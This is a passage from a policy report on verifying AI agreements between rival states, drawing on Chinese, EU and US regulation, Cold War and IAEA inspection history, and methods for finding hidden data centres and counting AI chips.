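China has had binding national rules for longer. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) describes how regulators there have spent four years building a system of mandatory model registration and testing, supported by technical standards, without dramatically slowing innovation. The central rule for chatbots and similar products is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. A company that offers the public a service capable of influencing opinion must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials can also demand information about the sources and labelling of training data and how the algorithm works.

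The assessments set concrete, checkable thresholds. Under the technical standard of 2024, a developer must keep a bank of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample. It must also refuse no more than 5 per cent of a second set of questions that it should answer. But the questions largely reflect the aim of controlling information online, which Sheehan identifies as the original purpose of Chinese AI regulation. A model could therefore pass without cheating and still help someone design a pathogen.

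The measures also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. If state A were China, its developer could run an untested model in its own laboratories for six months without having to file under the measures. The regulator publicly lists the services that have completed the process and their providers, but does not publish the assessments.

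Chinese institutions have addressed the more extreme risks in separate documents. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which Chinese standards and cybersecurity bodies published in September 2025, covers loss of control and the misuse of AI for weapons. Two months earlier, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing organisation Concordia AI had issued a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which proposes "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that a model must not cross. These documents are closer to what B wants to know than the filing rules are, but they are voluntary. Sheehan notes that technical research on frontier safety is a newer field in China than in the United States, while the Chinese government has much more practice at running a compulsory system.

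### The European comparison

The European Union's AI Act imposes binding duties aimed at severe risks. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. The Act's timetable gave the Commission enforcement powers over these models from August 2026.

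These duties matter for international verification because they apply to American and Chinese companies that put their models on the European market. They give a European regulator a legal right to information from a developer even if its chips, data centres and staff are all outside Europe. The right depends on the developer wanting European customers, much as export conditions depend on a buyer wanting the chips. It does not cover models that a developer keeps for research before release, and the Act excludes military and national security uses.

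| System | Is it binding? | Who sees the detailed results? | What does the public see? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US pre-release review | No, but the government has put heavy pressure on developers | Federal security and technology agencies | The executive order, but not the framework or the benchmark |
| CAISI agreements | No | CAISI, the developer and evaluators from other agencies | Announcements and the number of tests |
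| California and New York laws | Yes | State agencies receive incident reports and summaries of internal risks | Safety frameworks and reports on new models |
| Illinois law | Yes, mostly from 2027, with audits from 2028 | The auditor sees everything it needs; state agencies see a redacted report | As in California and New York, plus a redacted audit report |
| Chinese filing system | Yes, for services to the public | The Cyberspace Administration and its local offices | Names of services and providers |
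| EU AI Act | Yes, for models on the European market | The Commission's AI Office | A summary of the training data |

### Could another state rely on these records?

State B would have trouble getting the useful documents. The Illinois text lets a developer redact a published document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, and a Chinese verifier would probably want the redacted passages most. It also exempts incident reports and internal-risk summaries from freedom-of-information requests. Illinois officials may share incident reports with the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, but the text does not list foreign governments as recipients.

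Federal records are even harder to obtain. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported in mid-October that the review framework was still unpublished and that outsiders did not know whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the June action against Anthropic as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5. Britain's institute was testing Mythos 5 a month later, so the government has not shut out every foreign tester. But an ally's access is weak evidence of what access a rival could expect.

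If B received the complete files anyway, it could check them for inconsistencies and learn which tests the developer chose and when it ran them. But B could not tell whether A's officials had removed a file or had agreed with the developer not to create one. If A's government had ordered its whole industry to deceive B, which is the threat Baker and colleagues plan for, the regulator's signature would give B very little extra assurance.

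Domestic penalties for lying do not help much either. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that most of the law covers, the maximum first fine is 0.2 per cent of that revenue. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case, and the federal government would be unlikely to punish a developer for misleading a foreign government on its instructions.

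The records would also be hard to compare, because the American review starts from hacking ability, the Chinese assessment from forbidden content, and the European one from a broad category of systemic risk. Each government could provide an honest certificate that doesn't cover what another government most wants to know.

These records are still worth keeping. Under the Illinois retention rule, full audit reports from 2028 could be available well into the 2030s. If the United States and another country reached an agreement in the meantime, inspectors with proper access could check old reports against logs, chips and the accounts of former staff. A company that did not expect foreign inspectors when it wrote a document would have had less reason to tailor it to them.

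### Parallel national oversight

Under Sheehan's proposal, "AI safety in parallel", the United States and China would each regulate their own developers for their own reasons, whatever the other did. Neither government would need to accept the other's certificates, and binding agreements would be welcome but not required. The two countries would share testing methods and warnings about new threats through the dialogue their governments have agreed to establish and through unofficial expert meetings.

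The case for sharing safety techniques rests mainly on self-interest. A Chinese model that helps terrorists make a pathogen endangers Americans, and an American model that escapes its developer's control could do damage in China, so each side gains if the other gets better at safety. Sharing has risks, because a good test for a dangerous ability can reveal much of how to build it. Sheehan's rule of thumb is to share techniques that add far more safety than capability. If a method made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, Americans would probably want even an adversary to adopt it. Where the details are too sensitive, officials could discuss their general approach to testing instead.

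Technical exchange could also correct false assumptions. Sheehan argues that, without any information, leaders in each country will assume the other has abandoned safety to win the race. A long technical conversation makes it fairly clear whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk. Sheehan doesn't expect either side to take the other's word, and says each would gain confidence in the other's understanding, not its intentions.

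But a regulator in a closed national stack answers to the government that B is trying to check. Even if its engineers understand the risk and test models well, the government may order them to approve a model that failed. The problem also arises in the United States, where the Center for American Progress complains that the president can now decide in secret which American models to hold back and which to release. Americans have courts and elections to check their government, and a foreign government without those checks has even less reason to treat the process as independent.

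Sheehan concedes that parallel oversight may prove insufficient, and would presumably reply that it was never meant to provide independence. That seems right, but the approach can still help prevent laboratory accidents. Both governments want to avoid them, so a better test is likely to be used once they know about it. They have much less reason to be careful when skipping a precaution brings an advantage, for example by letting a developer use an untested model in its own research. A's regulator might then know exactly what had happened but be under orders not to tell B.

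## What do past inspection regimes teach about access and secrecy?

Since B cannot rely on A's regulator, it will want its own inspectors in A's data centres, and A will worry about what else they might see. Rival states have had this argument since the 1950s, over bomb tests, missile factories, reactors, chemical plants and laboratories. Some of these arguments ended with foreign inspectors living at the factory gate, and others with no checks.

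### Three inspections a year or seven

By 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been negotiating a ban on nuclear tests for more than four years. Seismometers could detect an underground explosion from far away but could not always distinguish it from an earthquake, so the Western governments wanted to send inspectors to the sites of some suspicious tremors. Kennedy reminded the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in a letter that the United States had once insisted on between twelve and twenty visits a year. By April 1963 it wanted seven, and Khrushchev had offered three. In a joint letter included in the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told Khrushchev that the difference "should not be impossible to resolve".

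The negotiators never resolved the dispute over inspections. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an account of the test-ban talks, records Khrushchev's view that more than three inspection visits would amount to spying. In July he withdrew his offer of even three. Ten days later the negotiators initialled a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors.

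Moscow and the West disagreed about the order of negotiation as well as the number of visits. Moscow wanted to fix the quota first and the procedures afterwards, while the West wanted the reverse. In the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*, the American negotiator William Foster calls a quota futile if other parts of the procedure could block the visits. B would have the same complaint if A granted seven visits a year to its data centres and then chose which rooms the inspectors could see.

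Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that neither number came from a technical expert. Each was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government could tolerate. The official summary supports this, as it records that Kennedy's officials disagreed about how many inspections they needed.

### Thirty Americans at Votkinsk

The United States and the Soviet Union eventually accepted intrusive inspections of each other, first in the 1987 INF Treaty, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The treaty's text, in the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* (1987), gave them three years to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres.

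A missile factory at Votkinsk, in the Urals, had assembled the SS-20, which the INF Treaty banned, and was still assembling the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The two missiles were hard to tell apart because they had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter from an official American history, describes how inspectors checked what left the plant. Up to 30 Americans could live beside it, patrol its perimeter and watch its exits day and night for up to 13 years, but they could never go inside. They measured any railcar large enough to hold a banned missile. An X-ray machine called CargoScan then measured the missile's second stage, which was 2.87 metres long in an SS-20 and 3.07 metres in an SS-25. Eight times a year the inspectors could also choose a canister and look inside it,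 so the Soviets could never be sure that an SS-20 hidden in another missile's canister would go unnoticed.

Soviet inspectors had matching rights at a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for American Pershing II missiles. A private company, Hercules, owned the plant, just as private companies own most American AI laboratories today. According to another chapter on the Federation of American Scientists site, an American general promised the local press that escorts would accompany the inspectors everywhere "to make sure they do what they have to, but no more".

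CargoScan caused the worst quarrel. In early 1990 Soviet officials objected to several features of the machine, including how the Americans stored its magnetic tapes, and in March they let missiles leave without a scan. The Americans protested at the level of foreign ministers. They also used their right to open a canister, which let them check one of the missiles while scanning was in dispute. Experts from both capitals then spent five days at the plant and agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without weakening the measurement. By the end of the month CargoScan was scanning railcars, the Federation of American Scientists chapter reports.

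The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed almost 2,700 missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The treaty lapsed in August 2019, after Washington accused Russia of breaking it (Congressional Research Service, *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, 2019). The inspection rights had expired in 2001, so inspectors had no chance to settle that dispute.

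### What Iraq changed

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) works on a much larger scale. Its traditional safeguards start from a state's declaration of its nuclear material. Inspectors measure and sample the material, then leave seals and cameras to show whether anything has moved between visits. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in 191 states, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

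Iraq showed how a state could accept such inspections and still build a weapons programme. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, notes that after the 1991 Gulf War the IAEA found thirty sites of nuclear activity, only one of which Iraq had declared as holding nuclear material. The *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol* reports that some of the secret work took place in buildings next door to those IAEA inspectors were visiting. The review mostly blames the limits of the system, although the agency also made mistakes. Inspectors were there to check what Iraq declared, and Iraq had not declared its weapons programme.

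Governments spent five years working out a remedy, the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol* explains that the aim widened from catching the diversion of declared material to also detecting undeclared material and activities. A state that accepts the protocol must open up its whole nuclear fuel cycle, including work that involves no nuclear material. Acceptance is voluntary, and by June 2025 the protocol was in force in 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements, according to the IAEA.

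Even with wider rights, inspectors have needed leads from others. According to an IAEA account, the agency's team in Iraq after the war worked partly from sanitised intelligence that governments passed on. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that inspectors went into Iran and found a breach only after an Iranian opposition group exposed the country's secret programme in 2002. B should not count on an inspectorate to discover a hidden data centre unaided, though satellites and other national sources might point to one.

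Iran also shows what happens when access stops. Its government has not told the agency how much of its enriched uranium survived American and Israeli attacks, or where it is. Kelly (2026), in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, reported in June that the inspectors' first task on returning would be to check whether their seals were intact and whether anything was missing. The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent before the fighting. A similar break in monitoring would be worse for B, because inspectors can still measure uranium when they return but cannot measure the computation a chip did while they were away.

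### Chemical plants and biological laboratories

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, allows inspections of both declared and undeclared sites. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) make routine visits to declared plants and have confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes in all. A member state that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection at short notice, almost anywhere, and the suspected state cannot refuse it, according to Wasil and colleagues.

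No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, written for Uppsala University, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari observe that states tend not to use this right when a great power backs the suspect. Syria, a Russian ally, joined the convention in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons. The OPCW investigated through fact-finding missions instead, and later suspended some of Syria's rights as a member. The right to request a challenge inspection may have deterred some other state from cheating, but the record can't show this, because a state that decided against cheating would leave no trace of the decision.

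The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectorate. States are supposed to raise suspicions through consultation. The Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years under this arrangement, until defectors exposed it. Negotiators spent the late 1990s working on a protocol to add verification, but the United States rejected it in 2001, partly out of concern for companies' proprietary information. Daley adds that the parties also disagreed about export controls and research on defences against biological attack.

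The technology also made agreement harder. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studies how civilian and military uses of the same technology affect cooperation. Daley draws on its comparison of missile silos with biotechnology. A silo is easy to recognise and stands apart from civilian life, while a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological agent, inside a plant full of commercial secrets. An inspector therefore has to see more of a biological plant than of a missile site, and still learns less about weapons.

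| Case | Open to inspectors | Who inspects | How often | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-ban talks, 1963 | Sites of unexplained tremors, under both proposals | Never settled | Three or seven visits a year | No inspections; underground testing continued |
| INF Treaty | The exits of one plant in each country, among other sites | Officials of the other party | Continuously for up to 13 years | Almost 2,700 missiles destroyed |
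| IAEA safeguards | Declared nuclear material, and more under the 1997 protocol | International staff | Nearly 3,000 verifications in 2025 | Broad coverage, but Iraq's secret programme escaped notice |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Declared plants and stocks; other sites on challenge | International staff | Routine visits every year; no challenge inspection | Declared stockpiles gone; Syria still used chemical weapons |
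| Biological Weapons Convention | Nothing | Nobody | Never | Defectors, not inspectors, exposed the Soviet programme |

### Who inspects whom

The Uppsala researchers looked for patterns in 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties, dating from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 95 per cent of cases. Treaties with many members used inspectors from an institution in 47.4 per cent of cases, against 4.9 per cent for bilateral ones. A treaty often contributes several mechanisms to the count, so these percentages rest on fewer independent decisions than it seems. The pattern still makes sense, because two governments can arrange mutual visits but almost two hundred could hardly all inspect one another.

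Institutional inspectors were also eight to nine times as likely as national ones to use remote monitoring, such as the IAEA's cameras and seals. By contrast, all ten clauses barring states from interfering with each other's satellites and similar means of observation came from bilateral treaties, as did all seven bans on deliberate concealment.

An agreement between the United States and China alone would resemble the INF Treaty, with one state's own officials inspecting the other's sites. Andersson Sundén and colleagues instead propose a new organisation under a multilateral treaty, which would rely mainly on continuous monitoring, with site visits as a backup. They also want unusual patterns of computing to trigger an inspection automatically, so that no state has to accuse a great power's ally. This would address that weakness in the chemical weapons regime if members could agree beforehand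 on what counts as unusual, but a busy laboratory does a lot of innocent computing that looks odd.

Inspection is less common than the famous cases suggest. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, examined 128 arms control agreements going back to 1817 and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

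### Why access frightens the inspected

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) uses a model of two states to explain why states so rarely accept inspectors, even when a deal would save both of them a lot of money on weapons. One state might arm and the other wants to check, so in this report's terms the first is the prover and the second is the verifier.

The verifier needs a good enough chance of catching a violation. In the model, the prover keeps the deal only if

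δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

τ is the chance that the verifier detects an attempt to arm in a given period, and λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds in that period. S is the value that the deal creates by sparing both sides an arms race or a war, and G is what the prover would gain by arming successfully rather than being punished for cheating. k is the cost of the attempt, and δ is the discount on later payoffs. The left side is what the prover stands to lose. It includes λ because a successful attempt becomes obvious even if the verifier doesn't detect it.

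As an invented example, let G be 10, S be 2 and k be 0.1, and ignore the discount. If an attempt has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding in each period, the verifier must be able to detect it about 39 per cent of the time. If the chance of success doubles to 20 per cent, the required detection rate rises to about 94 per cent. Coe and Vaynman therefore expect faster-moving technologies to need much closer monitoring.

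Inspectors who visit a base to look for one weapon may learn how to attack the base, so the prover can't simply grant more access until τ is high enough. Past some level of access, the verifier would gain more by exploiting what it had learned than by keeping the deal. An agreement with inspections is therefore possible only if some level of access would reassure the verifier and still be safe for the prover. Coe and Vaynman call this tension the transparency–security trade-off.

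Iraq is the most striking case of a state obstructing weapons inspectors to protect other secrets. Saddam Hussein had ended his weapons programmes by 1996, yet he obstructed inspections until the American invasion of 2003. The inspectors needed to see his palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to question the security office that had concealed the programmes. But he lived in the palaces, and the same office protected his life. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. American officials mostly took his obstruction as proof that he was hiding weapons.

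A verifier that can see enough from outside doesn't need access that would expose secrets. Britain, the United States and other naval powers limited their battleships in the 1920s without any inspections, because spies and newspapers were very likely to notice a battleship under construction. The same governments failed to limit aircraft and armies. Britain dreaded inspections partly because they would reveal how few weapons it had, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

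A closed national stack leaves B with fewer outside sources, so B needs more access, and it gives A more to lose by granting that access. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be riskier for a generally secretive state, and for any state that keeps the item limited by an agreement alongside other secrets. A may keep the weights of its best models, the methods used to train them and some of its military's work in one data centre.

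Their evidence has a weakness, though, because they judge the severity of the trade-off largely from what officials believed, and beliefs can change while the secrets stay the same. In the first round of INF talks, the United States demanded inspections "anytime anywhere", and Moscow refused. By the second round, Soviet leaders had decided that their generals were mainly hiding waste and incompetence, so they considered inspection safe enough even though the factories had changed little.

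### Does AI make the problem feed on itself?

Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University, thinks that the old difficulties will reinforce one another in AI. He imagines a limited agreement under which the United States and China would each declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let the other monitor it. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep tamper-evident records. A joint secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and could ask for a visit if something looked wrong.

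To check a declared run, the secretariat might want to know how many chips A has, how it connects them and how heavily it uses them. The same facts would show how quickly A could mobilise computing in a crisis and where its bottlenecks lie, so A would hold some information back. B would then be less certain that A was complying, and politicians in B who disliked the agreement could use that uncertainty to demand more access. Those demands would make A more worried about spying, and it would hold back more.

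According to Daley, AI speeds this up because the tools that help B spot a forbidden training run also help it infer other things from the same data. A series of routine monthly confirmations might reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments. A also has to consider what B could learn from the records it keeps once it has better tools in five years. Better monitoring could therefore make A less willing to accept any monitoring.

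This prediction is untested because no such regime exists, but much of the cycle has happened before. During the test-ban talks, for example, scientists found that an explosion in a large enough underground cavity would send out a weaker signal. Daley describes how opponents of a ban then played up this possibility, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to carry out.

The INF talks suggest that states moderate their demands for access when they would have to grant the same access themselves. American officials demanded access to any Soviet missile site until they considered giving Soviet inspectors the same rights in American plants, and concluded that they could not accept their own proposal. They then asked for less, and the two sides agreed on a treaty. Iraq had no inspectors in the United States, so American demands there were not restrained in the same way. In an AI agreement,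 the United States and China would each inspect the other, which gives both a reason to be moderate. This would work less well if one had a long lead in AI and therefore far more to hide.

Daley expects only to slow the cycle, not to break it. His main proposal is "filterability": a monitoring system should separate the finding on compliance from all other information, and let the inspected state check what the system has collected, kept and passed on. Arms controllers have worked on the same problem for decades, with some success.

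### Letting inspectors see less

One approach is managed access, which lets the host shield secrets unrelated to the inspection. In a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and restrict sample analysis to whether certain banned chemicals are present. If a site has many buildings, the host may have the inspectors pick a number of them at random to inspect. It must still make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden is innocent.

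The Chemical Weapons Convention's rules on managed access let the host log off its computers during an inspection. Chemical inspectors can manage without them because the evidence is in the pipes and tanks, but in an AI data centre it is on the computers. Managed access there could let inspectors check the building, the cabling and the number of chips, but they would need some other way to find out what the chips had been computing.

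In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union tested their measuring instruments together before relying on them. The two countries had agreed in 1974 to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons, but they disagreed about how to measure an explosion. The Americans favoured placing a cable in a hole near the bomb and measuring how fast the shock wave crushed it, which depends on the size of the blast. The Soviets preferred seismometers, which need no close access. In August, Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and in September, Americans measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan, using both methods each time. The rules that followed allowed both methods, with safeguards to stop the cable equipment from picking up secrets about the weapon. The 1974 treaty took effect in December 1990.

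The experiment replaced an argument about what instruments might reveal with measurements that both sides had seen. Political will was still necessary, but both leaders already had it. Daley hopes for something similar in AI. He cites the international Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods that later went into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but admits that there isn't that much time for AI.

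Inspecting warheads requires even stricter secrecy. The radiation from a warhead can show whether it is genuine, but a detailed reading would also reveal much of its design. An information barrier is a sealed system that takes the full reading, compares it with agreed limits and shows the inspector only a yes or a no, usually as a green or red light. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on equipment to check whether a closed container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade and whether there was more than an agreed amount. Britain and Norway later built a barrier together and rehearsed an inspection in which Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played the nuclear-armed state.

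The Americans and Soviets had faced a simpler version of the same problem with CargoScan, since the Americans only needed to tell one length from another and the Soviets wanted control over what happened to the images. Coe and Vaynman argue that this sensor helps explain why the treaty succeeded, because it gave the Americans enough evidence about the banned missile while revealing very little about the permitted one. The trade-off between access and secrecy is therefore partly an engineering problem, and better equipment can make a deal possible.

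However, no treaty has ever depended on information barriers for warheads. The host fears that the equipment will leak secrets, and the inspector fears that someone has rigged it to give a passing result. Each side therefore wants to examine it closely, and neither wants to leave the other alone with it. Anyone who had to rely on a rival's chips would face a similar problem.

Repeated yes-or-no answers also reveal more about a laboratory than about a warhead. A warhead in its container should give the same answer every year, but a laboratory's work changes every week, so a long series of answers becomes a record of its activity, which worries Daley. He mentions recent experiments that measured and reduced this leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but says they do not show that a whole regime could withstand a hostile state.

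Inspectors can use an information barrier to answer only some questions. It could show whether a training run used more than 10²⁶ operations, but not whether the developer tested its model properly.

### Where the comparison with weapons fails

The INF Treaty worked because inspectors could measure the 20-centimetre difference between two missiles at Votkinsk. There is no such physical difference between a chip that trains a medical model and one that trains a model for cyberattacks. Andersson Sundén and colleagues contrast this with sarin, a nerve agent with no civilian use, for which an inspector only has to establish whether it is present. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* makes the related point that the INF Treaty's physical measurements have no equivalent for confirming how a model will behave.

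Watching the exits would work less well for AI models than for missiles, because a missile has to leave its factory by rail or road, while a finished model can leave a data centre along a cable. Inspectors would have to watch the network traffic, perhaps by fingerprinting it without reading it.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, calls it a category error to treat AI as a weapon that inspectors can count and cap. In its view, AI is a general-purpose capability, and states compete over inputs such as computing, factories, talent and energy. That is a fair objection to counting models like missiles, but the IAEA has spent decades monitoring an input, nuclear material, which also has many peaceful uses. Coe and Vaynman argue that a ban on producing such material would be easier to verify than a ban on turning it into weapons, because production needs a few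 large, slow plants. Large clusters of chips look more like those plants than like workshops for assembling bombs.

Baker, who later led the RAND paper, reaches a fairly hopeful conclusion on similar grounds in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). He suggests that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying AI development that relies on thousands of specialised chips would be no worse than those that nuclear arms control has managed. The preparation includes developing ways to check hardware without exposing secrets, so his conclusion depends on technology that did not exist when he wrote.

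Software also changes faster than treaties do. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the chemical weapons inspection rules of 1997 largely still hold, whereas AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months. If developers learn to get the same abilities with half the computing power, a training run can stay below the agreed limit and still produce the model the limit was meant to prevent. Daley adds that a model can gain new abilities from extra computing while answering questions, without new training. The parties would have to revise the limit regularly, and each revision would give opponents of the agreement another chance to defeat it.

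Inspectors would be expensive as well. The Uppsala researchers estimate that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, against $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at leading AI developers. Employing 100 inspectors, about as many as the OPCW has, would cost between $50 million and $300 million a year at AI salaries, which governments could afford if they cared about the agreement. Keeping the inspectors loyal might be harder. The OPCW limits its staff to seven years' service, and an AI inspectorate with that rule would keep sending people who had seen inside A's laboratories back to an industry full of A's competitors.

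## Could hidden chips and data centres be found?

Even loyal and well-paid inspectors can only visit the sites they know about. Suppose state A opens all forty data centres on its list. If its developer trained the larger model at a forty-first, B's inspectors could report accurately on the other forty and still miss it. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that unless B can find hidden sites, it monitors only the computing that A chooses to show. They compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that, as a group, the proposals focus more on controlling known chips than on finding unknown ones.

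A hidden site matters only if it is big enough for a violation, and how big that is depends on the agreement. Four of the eight proposals would cap the size of a training run, at anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The site needed for a violation also gets smaller as training methods improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that training algorithms become about three times as efficient every year, so a model that took 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 two years later.

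### What outsiders can see

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by whose cooperation they need. For instance, B can study satellite images without asking A, but it needs A's permission to enter a building. The table sorts evidence of hidden sites in the same way and shows what changes if A makes its own chips.

| Evidence | What it can show | Does B need A's consent? | What changes if A makes its own chips |
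|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and thermal images | Large buildings with unusual cooling equipment or heat | No | Little, though less efficient chips would need more power and cooling |
| Electricity supply | Large, steady loads | Usually, because A's utilities hold the records | Little |
| Construction and procurement records | New sites, and orders for electrical and cooling equipment | Not for public documents or foreign suppliers' records | Foreign firms have no chip orders to show, but may still sell A other equipment |
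| Customs and chip sales | How many chips entered the country, and who bought them | No, if the seller is abroad | The records cover only old imports |
| Factory monitoring | How many chips the factory made, and where they went | Yes, if the factory is in A | B needs permission from A instead of from a third country |
| Intelligence | Potentially anything, including plans and orders | No | B has fewer foreign companies to learn from |
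| Staff interviews | Accounts that contradict one another | Yes | Chip workers are also under A's authority |
| Whistleblowers | Whatever a member of staff knows | Not for a tip, but yes for regular protected meetings | Chip workers can report too, but A controls their employer |

The largest sites are easy to find, and companies often announce them. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced the Hyperion data centre in July 2025, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Koopmanschap and Barten put the lower limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, enough to run 10,000 H100s or other chips with the same total speed ("H100-equivalents"). A site of that size usually has cooling towers or a large chiller plant, which would be unusual on another building that small. Smaller sites have cooling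 equipment that looks like that of many ordinary commercial buildings.

This limit comes from a single analysis of public images, by the researcher Joshua Clymer. The software recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed the smaller ones, of which there were only four. Intelligence agencies with better images may be able to find smaller sites.

The limit also assumes that nobody is hiding the site. If A is hiding one, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents would go undetected, although they think the upper end would be hard to hide. Satellites could also miss the few thousand chips that Baker and colleagues count as large-scale use, even if A didn't try to hide them.

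In a public search, Epoch AI combined building permits, company documents and satellite images, and located sites holding 15 per cent of the world's frontier AI chips. It had traced most of the chips to an owner, but often did not know where they were. It looked only for large sites, and a fuller search would find more. But Epoch AI warns, in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of computing, and that even a perfect analysis of a building may not show who is using it. The search would have less to start from in a country that publishes fewer permits and company documents.

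Electricity records have a similar weakness. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts day and night, whereas an office uses much less at night. Wasil and colleagues note that economists have compared China's electricity use with its reported growth and suggested that the growth figures were too high. B could similarly compare a site's power supply with its declared chips. To find an undeclared site, though, B would have to distinguish it from other heavy users. Researchers estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone. If A's utilities handed over their records, B would have a list of places to check.

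Banks could also flag large purchases of AI hardware. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) considers it easy to detect when a private company in a market economy spends hundreds of millions of dollars. B would have much less evidence if A's government controlled the buyer, the bank and the chip factory.

### Counting chips

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for data centres. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, most of them without AI chips, but fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible today because of its size and complexity, and expect it to remain so for some years.

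A verifier that knows how many chips a country has made can draw up a balance, much as nuclear inspectors do for uranium:

chips that should be there = production + imports − exports − losses

The verifier then compares the result with the number of chips that inspectors find on site, and the prover has to explain any shortfall. Chips are easier to count than uranium because they are separate units and can carry serial numbers, but the hard part is knowing how many the factories made.

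Suppose A says it has made 2,000,000 AI chips, imported 300,000, exported 100,000 and lost or scrapped 50,000. It should then have 2,150,000, and B's inspectors find exactly that many when they visit every declared site. But if A made 3 per cent more chips than it reported, there are another 60,000 that the inspectors had no reason to look for.

Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, a large model released in 2024, on 16,384 H100s. If A's chips were as fast as H100s, 60,000 of them would equal more than three and a half such clusters. If they were half as fast, they would equal almost two. To rule out a single missing cluster of 16,384 chips, B would have to know A's production to within about 0.8 per cent. This gets harder as the industry grows, because the same percentage error hides more chips.

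An outside estimate is unlikely to be that accurate. A factory cuts chips from silicon wafers, and some of the chips don't work. Even if B knew the number of wafers, its estimate would be about 3 per cent too low if it assumed that 60 per cent of the chips worked when the true figure was 62. B could use ASML's knowledge of where its lithography machines are to set a rough upper limit on production, but this would be far less precise than a count.

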